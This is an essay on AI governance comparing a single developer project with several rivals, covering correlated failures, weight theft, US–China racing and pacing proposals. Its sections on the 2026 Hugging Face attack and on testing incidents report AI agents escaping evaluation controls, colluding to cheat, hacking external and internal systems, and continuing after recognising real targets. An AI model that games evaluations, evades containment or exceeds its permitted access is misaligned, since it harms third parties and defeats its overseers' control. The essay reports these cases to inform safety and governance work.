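- The members can share their information and reasoning. This may not settle the disagreement, and sometimes sharing the information is the very step in dispute.
- Each can allow for the curse by asking what the step is probably worth if everyone else is less keen on it. In one version of their model, a person who would act alone on any estimate above 0 should wait for an estimate above 0.54 if one other person could act, and above 1 if three others could.
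- They can leave the decision to the group, through existing laws or a majority vote, whatever they privately think. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA until they had discussed the dangers together, and the moratorium held until they agreed on guidelines the next year.

Another rule, a deliberately silly one, lets only the tallest member decide. It removes the curse, since one person is as likely to be too cautious as too bold, but it gives no protection if the tallest member has poor judgment. Putting one steward in charge of a single project has much the same effect. A majority vote does better in the model because it follows the median opinion, so a project whose members vote has an advantage over one with a single boss. Separate developers could get the same advantage by voting if they all accepted the result.

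The unilateralist's curse is reversed when a step needs every member's agreement. Then the most pessimistic member decides, and the group does too little. Bostrom and colleagues give the vetoes in the United Nations Security Council as an example. A joint AI project that gave every member state a veto could similarly struggle to release a useful defensive tool, or even to halt a dangerous training run if halting needed unanimous consent.

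A single project can block a beneficial step without a formal veto, because no one else can take it. If a step in the model has a true value of +1, a lone decision-maker takes it 84% of the time, while among five people at least one almost always does. Publishing evidence that a popular training method is unsafe might be such a step.

*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that people who acted alone have mostly done the world good. Bostrom and colleagues had already raised this objection, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that a vote including outsiders might have favoured Ellsberg. They add that people in the past may have deferred too much to authority, and that the curse may have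 happened to offset this bias. The historical record is also a poor guide to steps that nobody can undo, because it consists of mistakes that people survived.

### Whether one bad system is enough

If other developers' systems can contain a bad one, having more developers can reduce the risk of a catastrophe. With five independent developers and a 5% risk of failure for each, the chance that two or more fail is 2.3%. So if a catastrophe took two failures, five developers would be safer than one, which would have a 5% risk of failing. If two bad systems together always caused a catastrophe, but the other four developers could stop a lone bad system 87% of the time, five developers would be about as safe as one.

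If developers can contain each other's failures, the risk is higher when those failures coincide, because there may be no sound system left when one is needed. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, calculate that ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time have a one in ten billion chance of all failing if they are independent, but a 10% chance if they always fail together. Their calculation is about layers of protection for AI systems, but the same holds for developers that are supposed to protect the world from each other's mistakes. If a single failure is fatal, however, having several developers is safer when their failures coincide, since the extra developers then add little risk.

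The critic who made the urn argument thought that containment would usually fail because attack is easier than defence. People are easy to kill, so an AI could extort a lot from a few of them by threatening them or their families. Engineered pandemics also seem easier to start than to stop. A developer would therefore gain little by finishing a well-aligned system three months before someone else built a misaligned one. He accepted that some defences would work, but most of the ones he could think of, such as controlling who may use advanced computing power, amounted to central control of AI development.

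Forethought's side replied that one good developer might keep the others from going wrong. It could find a reliable alignment method and share it, produce convincing evidence that standard training leads to AI that seeks power, or show that careful development can be worthwhile. More developers mean more attempts at all of these. Forethought's side argued that five projects, two of which have solved alignment, are better than one project with a two-in-five chance of having solved it. The critic thought a shared solution probably would make a real difference, but he doubted companies would hand such valuable secrets to competitors. He saw only a 30% chance that convincing evidence of danger would make a meaningful difference.

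The two sides were closer than this suggests, because the defender of several projects expected one good developer to matter more than one bad one only at the capability levels of the next few years, and accepted that this could easily reverse once AI could design weapons capable of ending the world. If that is right, the case for a single project gets stronger as AI improves, and a merger that would be premature now might make sense later. But a merger takes time to arrange, and nobody knows in advance when one bad developer will start to matter more than one good one.

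### The attack on Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 gave some evidence about containment. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how models that the company was testing for hacking ability got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, while looking for ways to cheat on the test. No human directed them to do this.

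*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the findings of two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents, running in separate test environments, used an improvised message board to help each other cheat, and 700 of them joined the attack. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol for roughly 5%. OpenAI quotes some agents that read the board, judged the attack unethical and declined to take part.

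Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did, and it had capable AI of its own to help contain it. It disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before an alert at OpenAI led staff there to investigate. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged on 21 July that, before the two companies were in contact, Hugging Face's security team and AI agents had detected and stopped the activity on their systems and had begun to reconstruct it with their own open-source models.

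This is encouraging for the view that others can defend against a bad system, but the test was easy in some respects. The agents were pursuing a better score and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Even so, they had several days to work and copied some private data. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could have caused catastrophic damage. He worries that such a swarm could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months of his September essay.

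The incident also shows the danger of a *single point of failure*, a part of a system that has no backup. A team at OpenAI had seen some of the warning signs in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in July did not understand what those signs meant. The company had monitoring that could have raised the alarm more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face, but was not running it on these tests. If a single project made the same mistakes, outsiders would have to defend themselves with older models or whatever AI the project had chosen to share.

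### How far failures coincide

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look through its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open. Similar cases soon emerged elsewhere. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) covered one with OpenAI's models, Meta confirmed another to Fortune (2026), and Google confirmed three in September (Sabin, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, 2026).

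All four companies had hired the same testing firm, Irregular. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the disclosures to a single test scenario, in which the name of a made-up company happened to match a real web address. Such accidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the firm's advanced simulations. If the developers' failures had been independent, something so rare would have been very unlikely to happen to all four within a few months. Because the developers shared a supplier, having several of them did not prevent a single point of failure.

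The models responded differently, however. Google's model stopped when it realised that it had entered a real company's systems. Among Anthropic's, Claude Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that its target was real, Claude Mythos 5 convinced itself that it was still in a simulation, and a newer research model stopped. Anthropic warns against reading much into three isolated cases, but they do suggest that models from the same company can differ as much as models from different companies, which is another reason to count systems and not just developers.

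The attack on Hugging Face had other causes. OpenAI's models broke out by themselves, which the company attributes partly to training that had rewarded cheating and partly to test problems that the models could not solve but kept attempting. Other developers train their models in broadly similar ways, so their models may fail in the same way. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents of agents acting against their developers' or users' intentions, across all the major AI companies. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques and tentatively concluded that many of the conditions that make one fail would make others fail too.

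The evidence about ordinary mistakes is more systematic. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed more often in their errors, even across companies. With accuracy controlled for, coming from the same company raised agreement on these questions by only about 2 percentage points. By this measure, a merger would sacrifice little diversity, because different companies' models already tend to make the same mistakes.

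*The Oracle's Fingerprint (2026)* found a similar pattern in forecasting, where the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 on 568 questions about future events. The paper suggests this is because the models learn from much the same internet text and then go through similar training. But *The Subjectivity of Monoculture (2026)* cautions that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one would expect anyway, since some questions are hard for everybody.

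A wrong answer in an exam is very different from an attempt to break out of a test. Shared errors still matter for containment, because developers increasingly use one model to check another. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated less accurate models because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given. An AI from one company may therefore miss some of the faults it is supposed to catch in another's system.

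Overall, this evidence fits the middle column of the table better than either extreme, though nobody knows how much of the risk is shared. If a single failure is fatal, five developers would then be more dangerous than one equally careful project, but by less than the usual figure of 23% implies.

### Theft of model weights

Anyone who steals a single project's model can become another developer. The thief can remove the model's safeguards and does not need to be as skilled or careful as the project that built it.

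A single project would have fewer systems to protect and more money and expertise for each, probably including help from government security agencies. If there are several projects, a thief can choose the one with the weakest defences. The critic in the discussion of Forethought's paper illustrated this with invented figures. If attackers have a 50% chance of stealing from one big project, and a 33% chance against each of three smaller ones because they must divide their efforts, the chance that at least one theft succeeds is 70%. For the three to be as secure as the single project, the chance against each would have to be about 21%. As with misalignment, this calculation assumes that each project's risk is independent, but companies that use the same software or suppliers may share the same vulnerability.

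Forethought gives several reasons why a single project might still not be safer. Its weights would be more valuable, so they would attract more serious attacks sooner, leaving less time to prepare. Some security weaknesses increase with the number of staff and buildings, and a large enough project could have more of them than several small companies combined. Governments could also require strict security at separate companies, or provide it. Forethought concludes that a single project's weights would be harder to steal but that more people would try harder to steal them, and it does not know which effect is larger.

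Outside suppliers are a weak point under either arrangement. Jungco (2026) writes in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* that in April 2026 Anthropic investigated a report that an unauthorised group was using its restricted model Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor's system. The group reportedly used the model but did not steal its weights. A single project would also need contractors, probably more than any one company has now.

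The danger can also come from a developer's own AI. During the July incident, OpenAI's agents gained full administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. Afterwards OpenAI locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible and tightened access to others. Defences designed to keep out foreign spies may do little against a developer's own AI, because it has to run on the developer's computers to be useful.

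Forethought expects that merging developers into one better-defended project would stop weaker groups, such as criminals and terrorists, from stealing models. It might not stop China, which has the skill to attack such a project and would have even more reason to try. The benefit against weaker groups is also temporary as long as Chinese developers publish the weights of models that are only months behind the best, because those groups can wait and download a comparable model unless a security agreement also covers open-weight developers.

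## Using a lead over rivals to slow down

A project that is far enough ahead of its rivals can pause and still finish first. Forethought thinks a pause would matter most between human-level AI and superintelligence, when AI first threatens human survival and safety work is especially valuable. This is another argument for a single project. If the American companies pooled their chips and researchers, they might speed up enough to pull further ahead of China, and could then go slowly at the dangerous stage.

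The plan fails if pooling does not speed up the work, if China speeds up just as much, or if the people in charge refuse to stop.

### What pooling does to the lead

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the American companies would reach the dangerous stage in 24 months if they worked separately, and a Chinese rival would reach it nine months later. Pooling their resources saves the Americans three months, but the merger alarms the rival, which pools its own resources and arrives four months sooner.

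| | Leader reaches the dangerous stage | Rival reaches it | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate companies | Month 24 | Month 33 | 9 months |
| Pooling, no response | Month 21 | Month 33 | 12 months |
| Pooling, and the rival responds | Month 21 | Month 29 | 8 months |

The merger has shortened the lead from nine months to eight. It would have lengthened the lead only if it had saved the leader more time than the rival saved by responding.

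Even if the rival does not respond, pooling adds no time overall, because the rival still arrives in month 33. It only moves three months of preparation from before the dangerous stage to after its start. Safety researchers gain from this if they learn more per month with very capable systems than without them. They probably would, since they could study those systems and use them as assistants. But *Against racing to AGI* points out that laws, public debate and agreements between governments take time, and that better AI does little to speed them up. If the rival does respond, the leader has less time both before the dangerous stage and during it.

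A single project might still make better use of an eight-month lead over China than separate companies would of a nine-month lead. If the leading American company has a domestic competitor one month behind it, it can pause for only about a month before that competitor catches up, however far behind China is. A single project could use the whole eight months, and separate companies could use all nine if a law or an agreement made them stop together.

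Current estimates of the lead also start at about three months, and nine is at the long end. With a three-month lead, the same gain and loss would leave only two months for a pause. Even eight months may not be enough, since the risk in Gan's model was still high when a lone lab could take up to a year longer.

### Whether pooling speeds up the work

Forethought expects that combining the West's computing power would speed up development, but does not estimate by how much. The gain could be proportionally smaller than the increase in computing power. If every tenfold increase brought the same improvement, five equal companies that pooled their chips would get a one-time gain of about 70% of that improvement. They could also stop repeating each other's experiments and share techniques they now keep secret. Computing power may matter more as AI takes over more of the research, which would make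 pooling more useful late in development.

But Forethought expects a single project to be more bureaucratic and perhaps less innovative. Five companies that disagree about the most promising method will try several, while one management may back a single method and be wrong. The merger would also take time. If moving staff, combining software and settling who is in charge delayed research by three months, that would erase the gain in the example.

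Better security against theft is another way to lengthen the lead, and it doesn't bring the dangerous stage any closer. A rival that can copy the model weights is behind only by the progress the leader has made since the last theft. *Against racing to AGI* reports that people generally placed AI companies in 2025 at level two or three on a common five-level scale of security, where the top level means keeping out the best-equipped states. Rivals can also narrow the gap legally or semi-legally through *distillation*, training their own model on the answers of a better one.

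### How the rival might respond

China could respond to an American merger by merging its own developers, perhaps faster and more efficiently than the United States. It could also try harder to steal American models, or try to slow the United States down, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Forethought's best guess is that an American merger would intensify the race between the two countries without making an American win much more likely. It accepts that this could be wrong if China has too few chips to compete, or if the American merger goes surprisingly well.

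How strongly China responds depends partly on how hard it is already trying, since a country racing at full speed can't speed up much more. *Against racing to AGI* cites research from 2025 that found no good evidence that China was racing to AGI, and in October 2026 Rendall and colleagues wrote that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, China has plenty of room to speed up, and an American project could start a race.

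A rival might also use force. Rendall and colleagues note that states have gone to war before to stop another state from gaining a decisive advantage, but they question whether this would happen with AI. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may not be enough to stop a rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine either country bombing a nuclear power's data centres over research that looks harmless. Still, the United States risked nuclear war over the Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take a similar risk if the other side's AI were visibly improving itself. A national project to build superintelligence would make the prospect harder to dismiss. If that project then paused just short of its goal, a frightened rival would have months to act.

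In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which each country deters the others from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage their projects, with attacks on data centres as a last resort. *Against racing to AGI* is undecided about the idea. Deterrence could buy time for safety research and diplomacy, but it would work only while frontier AI needs large data centres that others can find. If defences against hacking and sabotage became very good, missiles would be the only threat left. Deterrence also requires every government to understand that the others take superintelligence seriously enough to attack.

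### Whether anyone would stop

*Against racing to AGI* uses a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. In it, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger begins when AI becomes more capable than its developers know how to handle. Developers can use tests to learn when they are getting close to that limit, but they can stay below it only by stopping. A developer that would lose too much by stopping gains little from learning that its next model is dangerous.

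A lead gives a developer time to pause, but it doesn't make anyone want to. Forethought warns that if a merger is partly meant to beat China, politicians may find a pause harder to defend, even with a bigger lead than they would otherwise have had. The Manhattan Project continued even after Germany had surrendered. The leader might also prefer to spend its eight months pressing ahead. If superintelligence would let it dominate its rivals, a pause would delay that dominance and perhaps forfeit it.

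The leader also wouldn't know exactly how long its lead was. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. A government that estimated its lead at four to twelve months might dare to pause for only four, or for less if it suspected a secret Chinese project.

### The case against racing

All this assumes that it is worth being first. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who wrote *Against racing to AGI*, deny that racing serves even the likely winner. By racing they mean making speed the main aim, which includes avoiding rules that might slow one's own developers. They compare the choices of two countries using made-up payoffs, and ask readers to pay attention only to their order:

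| What happens | Payoff according to advocates of racing | Payoff according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries hold back | 3 | 5 |
| This country races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| This country holds back alone | 0 | 0 |

The advocates' payoffs make the race a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make three changes.

They assign a lower payoff to the case where both sides race because a race makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely. AI might escape control, but even AI that obeys its owners could help a small group seize power, provoke a preventive war, disrupt society faster than it can adapt, or gradually take over so many decisions that people lose control. Solving alignment would remove only the first of these dangers. They also fear that AI could make nuclear war more likely by helping one side find the other's submarines and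 missiles and by leaving leaders less time to decide.

Racing alone is less attractive because the winner may not be able to dominate its rivals. A small lead may not be enough if the loser's AI is nearly as good, and military strength also depends on making weapons in large numbers. An intelligence explosion could produce a much larger lead, but it would also make it more likely that no human controls the result.

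Finally, they raise the payoff for both holding back, because the countries could cooperate, for example on testing, preventing misuse and ways to check that everyone keeps to an agreement. Each country then does best by doing what the other does. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the other will too.

The last change is decisive, because without it racing would never be worse than holding back. A country would get 3 either way if the other country held back, and 1 instead of 0 by racing if the other country raced. So the argument depends on whether cooperation is feasible. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that rivals cooperated during the Cold War, but they admit that there are few concrete proposals for enforcing an agreement on AI. They take no position on what a country should do if it is certain that its rival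 will race whatever it does. But if a race would probably end in human extinction, even that certainty would not be a good reason to join in.

Rendall and colleagues, two of whom wrote the earlier paper, reach a similar conclusion using international relations. They warn that the United States could lose the race, that the race could lead to war, and that humanity could lose control of AI whichever country is ahead. On the risk of war, they add that a weaker state losing ground might let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating that decision. They advise the United States to improve AI safety, by itself and with others, and to avoid provoking a race.

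### The case for being first

Sam Altman and Dario Amodei have said that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* reportedly influenced policymakers in Washington, wrote that in the race to AGI "the free world's very survival will be at stake".

The best reply to the two papers starts from the question Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open. Nobody can be sure that China will hold back, and by the time its intentions are clear, it may be too late to catch up. If the United States holds back and China doesn't, the world still faces most of the dangers of advanced AI, and a dictatorship may gain power that it never has to give up. If the United States stays ahead, it can at least choose to pause. Advocates of staying ahead add that safety researchers need frontier models to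 study, so slowing AI development would slow their work too.

This is a good argument against falling behind, and it gives a country a reason to use part of its lead for safety. It does not justify putting speed above everything else, because a country that never uses its lead gains none of that safety. But China could not easily tell whether a rival wanted a lead in order to pause or in order to win, because the rival would behave the same way until the pause began. The argument also assumes that the winner stays democratic. Forethought asks whether people should prefer a world in which the United States is more likely to beat China but also more likely to become a dictatorship, and does not claim to know the answer.

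### What the United States and China have agreed

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026. At their September summit in Washington, they agreed to set up a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents and established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes near-identical announcements by the two governments. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reported that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought the new working groups could keep problems from escalating.

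Trump has been unwilling to go much further. At the time of the summit, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A week later, he rejected the idea of joint safety work, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), and announced the voluntary accord with six American companies.

His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has sounded somewhat more open to cooperation. In a speech on 10 November, he said he expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). But a week later, neither side had said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*,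 2026).

Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and for keeping AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump said he opposed global rules that could constrain AI. The next day Bessent announced that the two had agreed that AI should never start a major military operation without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's report does not mention such an agreement.

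If both countries keep to it, the military agreement would reduce one of the dangers that Rendall and colleagues describe. The alert channel could help in an emergency like the attack on Hugging Face, especially if one country's AI broke into the other's systems. But nothing the two governments have announced limits how fast either country develops AI or lets one inspect the other's projects. There also seems to be no public account of the dialogue session due in November. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

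Competition continues alongside these talks. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in other countries. Bessent said American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which people were using in cyberattacks. He did not suggest using the lead to pause.

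### A single project in one country or alliance

Merging all the developers in the United States, or in the West, into a single project would end the race among them, but the project would still have to compete with China. It could pause for no longer than its lead over China lasted, and the merger itself might have shortened that lead.

Such a project would therefore do best to lengthen its lead in ways that don't bring the dangerous stage closer. Better security is the clearest example. Restricting the rival's access to chips also slows it without speeding up the leader, but this makes the rivalry more hostile and gives China a reason to build up its own chip industry. Bessent said that Chinese companies were ordering few of the Nvidia chips they may still buy, as China tries to develop its own, though he thought China was many years behind.

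A national project could also make a deal with China easier to keep. A government that controls the country's only frontier developer can promise to stop it, and inspectors would have fewer organisations to watch. But if the United States merged its companies first and explained later that it had only wanted time for a pause, China would already have had reason to speed up. China would have less cause for alarm if, before the merger, the United States committed to a pause that China could check.

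Without such a commitment, the argument that merging would allow a longer pause is weak. It holds only if China responds mildly or if nothing else could make the American companies pause together. If China responds as strongly as in the example and a law could make the companies pause together, they would have nine months for a pause if they stayed separate and eight if they merged.

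## Cooperation between developers that stay separate

Developers can cooperate in limited ways without merging, with each keeping its own staff, models and customers. The table lists these arrangements, starting with the one that requires a developer to give up the least independence and ending with one that is almost a merger.

| Arrangement | What the developer gives up | Where things stand | Binding in law? |
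|---|---|---|---|
| Shared standards | The freedom to set its own minimum precautions | Six American companies signed an accord in September 2026, and three were planning a standards body | No |
| Outside evaluators | Some of its secrecy | Anthropic has let evaluators in, and OpenAI has promised to | No |
| Limits on pace | The freedom to train and use models whenever it likes | There is no agreement, but Anthropic has delayed one model by itself | No |
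| A promise to join a rival that is ahead | Its own project | OpenAI made such a promise in 2018 | No, though OpenAI has to publish it |

### Shared standards

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of checks that each company should have:

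1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and keep the model from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that makes sure these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses them.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

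The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. A company that had neglected these precautions would become safer by adopting them. But each company still decides how strict its controls are and how fast it trains, so it could have all four layers in place and still race. The principle behind the document, quoted in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), is that every company is responsible for "developing its own technology safely".

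The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves, though the text says lawmakers may one day turn the four layers into law. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

A standards body could go further by testing models itself. OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google to create one (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who in July called for an American organisation, funded mostly by the industry, to test the most powerful systems before their public release. He based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that oversees American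 brokers.

That authority can fine brokers or expel them from the business. It has this power because American law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join, and a government regulator supervises it. If AI companies founded a similar body without a law requiring membership, a developer that disliked its test results could leave.

Testing before public release would also come too late to catch some dangers. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, ran on a research model that OpenAI had not released. Developers that rely on the same tests may also share the same blind spots, as four of them did when they hired Irregular.

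### Outside evaluators

An auditor who sees only the finished model can't tell much about how the company trained it. In September Amodei proposed *embedded evaluators*, people from an independent organisation such as METR who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training methods as well as its models. They would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Anthropic committed to this without waiting for other companies. Sam Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. By the end of November, Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators, according to Amodei.

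Independent evaluators who could inspect every company would also make other agreements easier to keep. Developers would be less tempted to break an agreement if they couldn't hide their progress, and they could trust each other's promises more.

Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors have an effect only because serious government penalties back them up. The evaluators have no such backing. If they report that a company has broken a promise, the company can change its behavior, but it can also dispute the finding or end the arrangement. The company may lose staff and customers because of bad publicity, but publicity has the least effect on developers that care little about their reputation, and those developers most need watching.

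Amodei seems to accept part of this, since he now wants a law requiring every frontier developer to admit evaluators. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that he also wants "rigorous, mandatory testing" by government agencies or by organisations they license.

### Limits on pace

Standards and evaluators don't stop developers from racing. *Pacing* means deliberately limiting how fast capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up. It could bring most of the safety benefit that people expect from a merger, as Gan's common rule does in his model.

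The idea became prominent in July 2026 through *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, so that a slowdown would be possible if it became necessary. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI were among the signers.

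The signatories wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Race models assume this pressure, and because the signatories work for the competing developers, their statement is better evidence of it than any of the experiments with games. But the statement only shows what the signatories believe, and employees who were happy with the pace had no reason to sign.

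On 12 September Amodei published a plan with three steps:

1. Every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress", with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, if developers spend the time on alignment. For the third step, he considers a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, the most feasible agreement. Testing models before release would be harder to agree on, and limiting the speed of AI that improves itself would be harder still.

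#### What a limit would look like

In mid-November Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complained that nobody knew what pacing meant or how it would work. There are at least three proposals:

- **A waiting period.** When a developer has trained a significantly more capable model, it may not use that model to improve future ones for a certain time. Amodei suggested 60 to 90 days at first, in the sequel to his essay that he published on 30 November.
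- **Capability thresholds.** The government blocks the training or use of models that reach certain capabilities unless safety and security have improved to match. Amodei wants this too.
- **A cap on computing power.** Developers may use only so much of it for AI research. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose example Gan used, prefers a cap to thresholds.

Each is hard to apply for a different reason. A waiting period requires someone to decide which models are "significantly" more capable, and a developer might avoid the rule by making many small improvements. Thresholds require a judgment about how much safety is enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, writes that disputes over such judgments seem unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so immature, though he still wants the government to have the power to block models.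 A cap is probably the easiest to check, because inspectors can count chips, but it limits developers less as researchers learn to do more with the same chips.

Limits on American companies would also slow Chinese developers somewhat. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, point out that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. Pacing would therefore reduce the American lead less than one might first expect, though it would not slow China's own research.

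#### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic has also slowed down on its own. Amodei announced on 30 November that it had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He said no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to safety projects. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research.

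Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, in a passage reproduced by StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. The AI Futures Project estimated how much later AI would reach certain milestones because of the delay, and because of waiting periods:

| Measure | Median postponement |
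|---|---|
| A single six-week delay in pretraining | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| A 14-day waiting period, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks for the full automation of AI research, and 4 weeks for the automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| A 60- to 90-day waiting period from January 2027, applied to every improvement | About 2 months for AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months for white-collar work |

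Lifland thinks the first figure is slightly too low and the last two are highly uncertain. Losing six weeks in pretraining makes so little difference because Anthropic's staff and existing models can keep improving the methods that the next model will use, so they probably recover most of the lost time. A waiting period has a larger effect because it recurs with each new model and interrupts the use of one model to help build the next.

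The delay may still have been useful even if the estimate is right. Anthropic wanted to secure its weights before it had a more capable model that someone could steal, and it can do that even if dangerous capabilities arrive at almost the same time as before. The estimate also covers only the delay in pretraining and leaves out the staff who changed jobs.

The delay is evidence against the simplest version of the race argument, in which no developer sacrifices anything for safety unless its rivals do. It fits better with Armstrong's model, in which the leader takes as many precautions as its lead allows. Anthropic had the best publicly available AI model when it announced the delay. Armstrong's model also predicts that Anthropic will be less willing to delay if a rival catches up.

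#### How much time is enough

Amodei and Lifland disagree about how long a slowdown has to last. Amodei believes developers can make the risks very small if they make the right choices. He considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international deal. He would resume only if China was determined to race anyway, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

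If solving alignment takes only another year or two, the American companies might gain most of that time by slowing down together. If it takes many years, they can't gain enough time without China's cooperation, whether they coordinate or merge.

#### Promises that depend on others

A developer that doesn't want to be the first to slow down can promise to do so if the others do. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, quotes a leading company as expecting that it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. If every developer made this promise and evaluators could confirm that each kept it, all of them could stop without anyone falling behind. But the company stated only an expectation, which is weaker than a commitment, and rivals that exchange firmer promises may be breaking the law.

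### The antitrust problem

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a major US antitrust law, forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. A company that slows down by itself, as Anthropic did, has made no agreement. If competitors agree to slow down together, their customers get worse products than they otherwise would, and a court may see the agreement as like any other plan to limit competition.

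Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices, as illegal *per se*, regardless of the companies' reasons. They judge most others by the *rule of reason*, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it. Joint safety research would probably pass. An agreed pause is more doubtful, because its purpose is to reduce competition for a time, and safety may not count as a benefit. An expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) points to a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court rejected the National Society of Professional Engineers' defence of its ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that low bids would lead to unsafe work.

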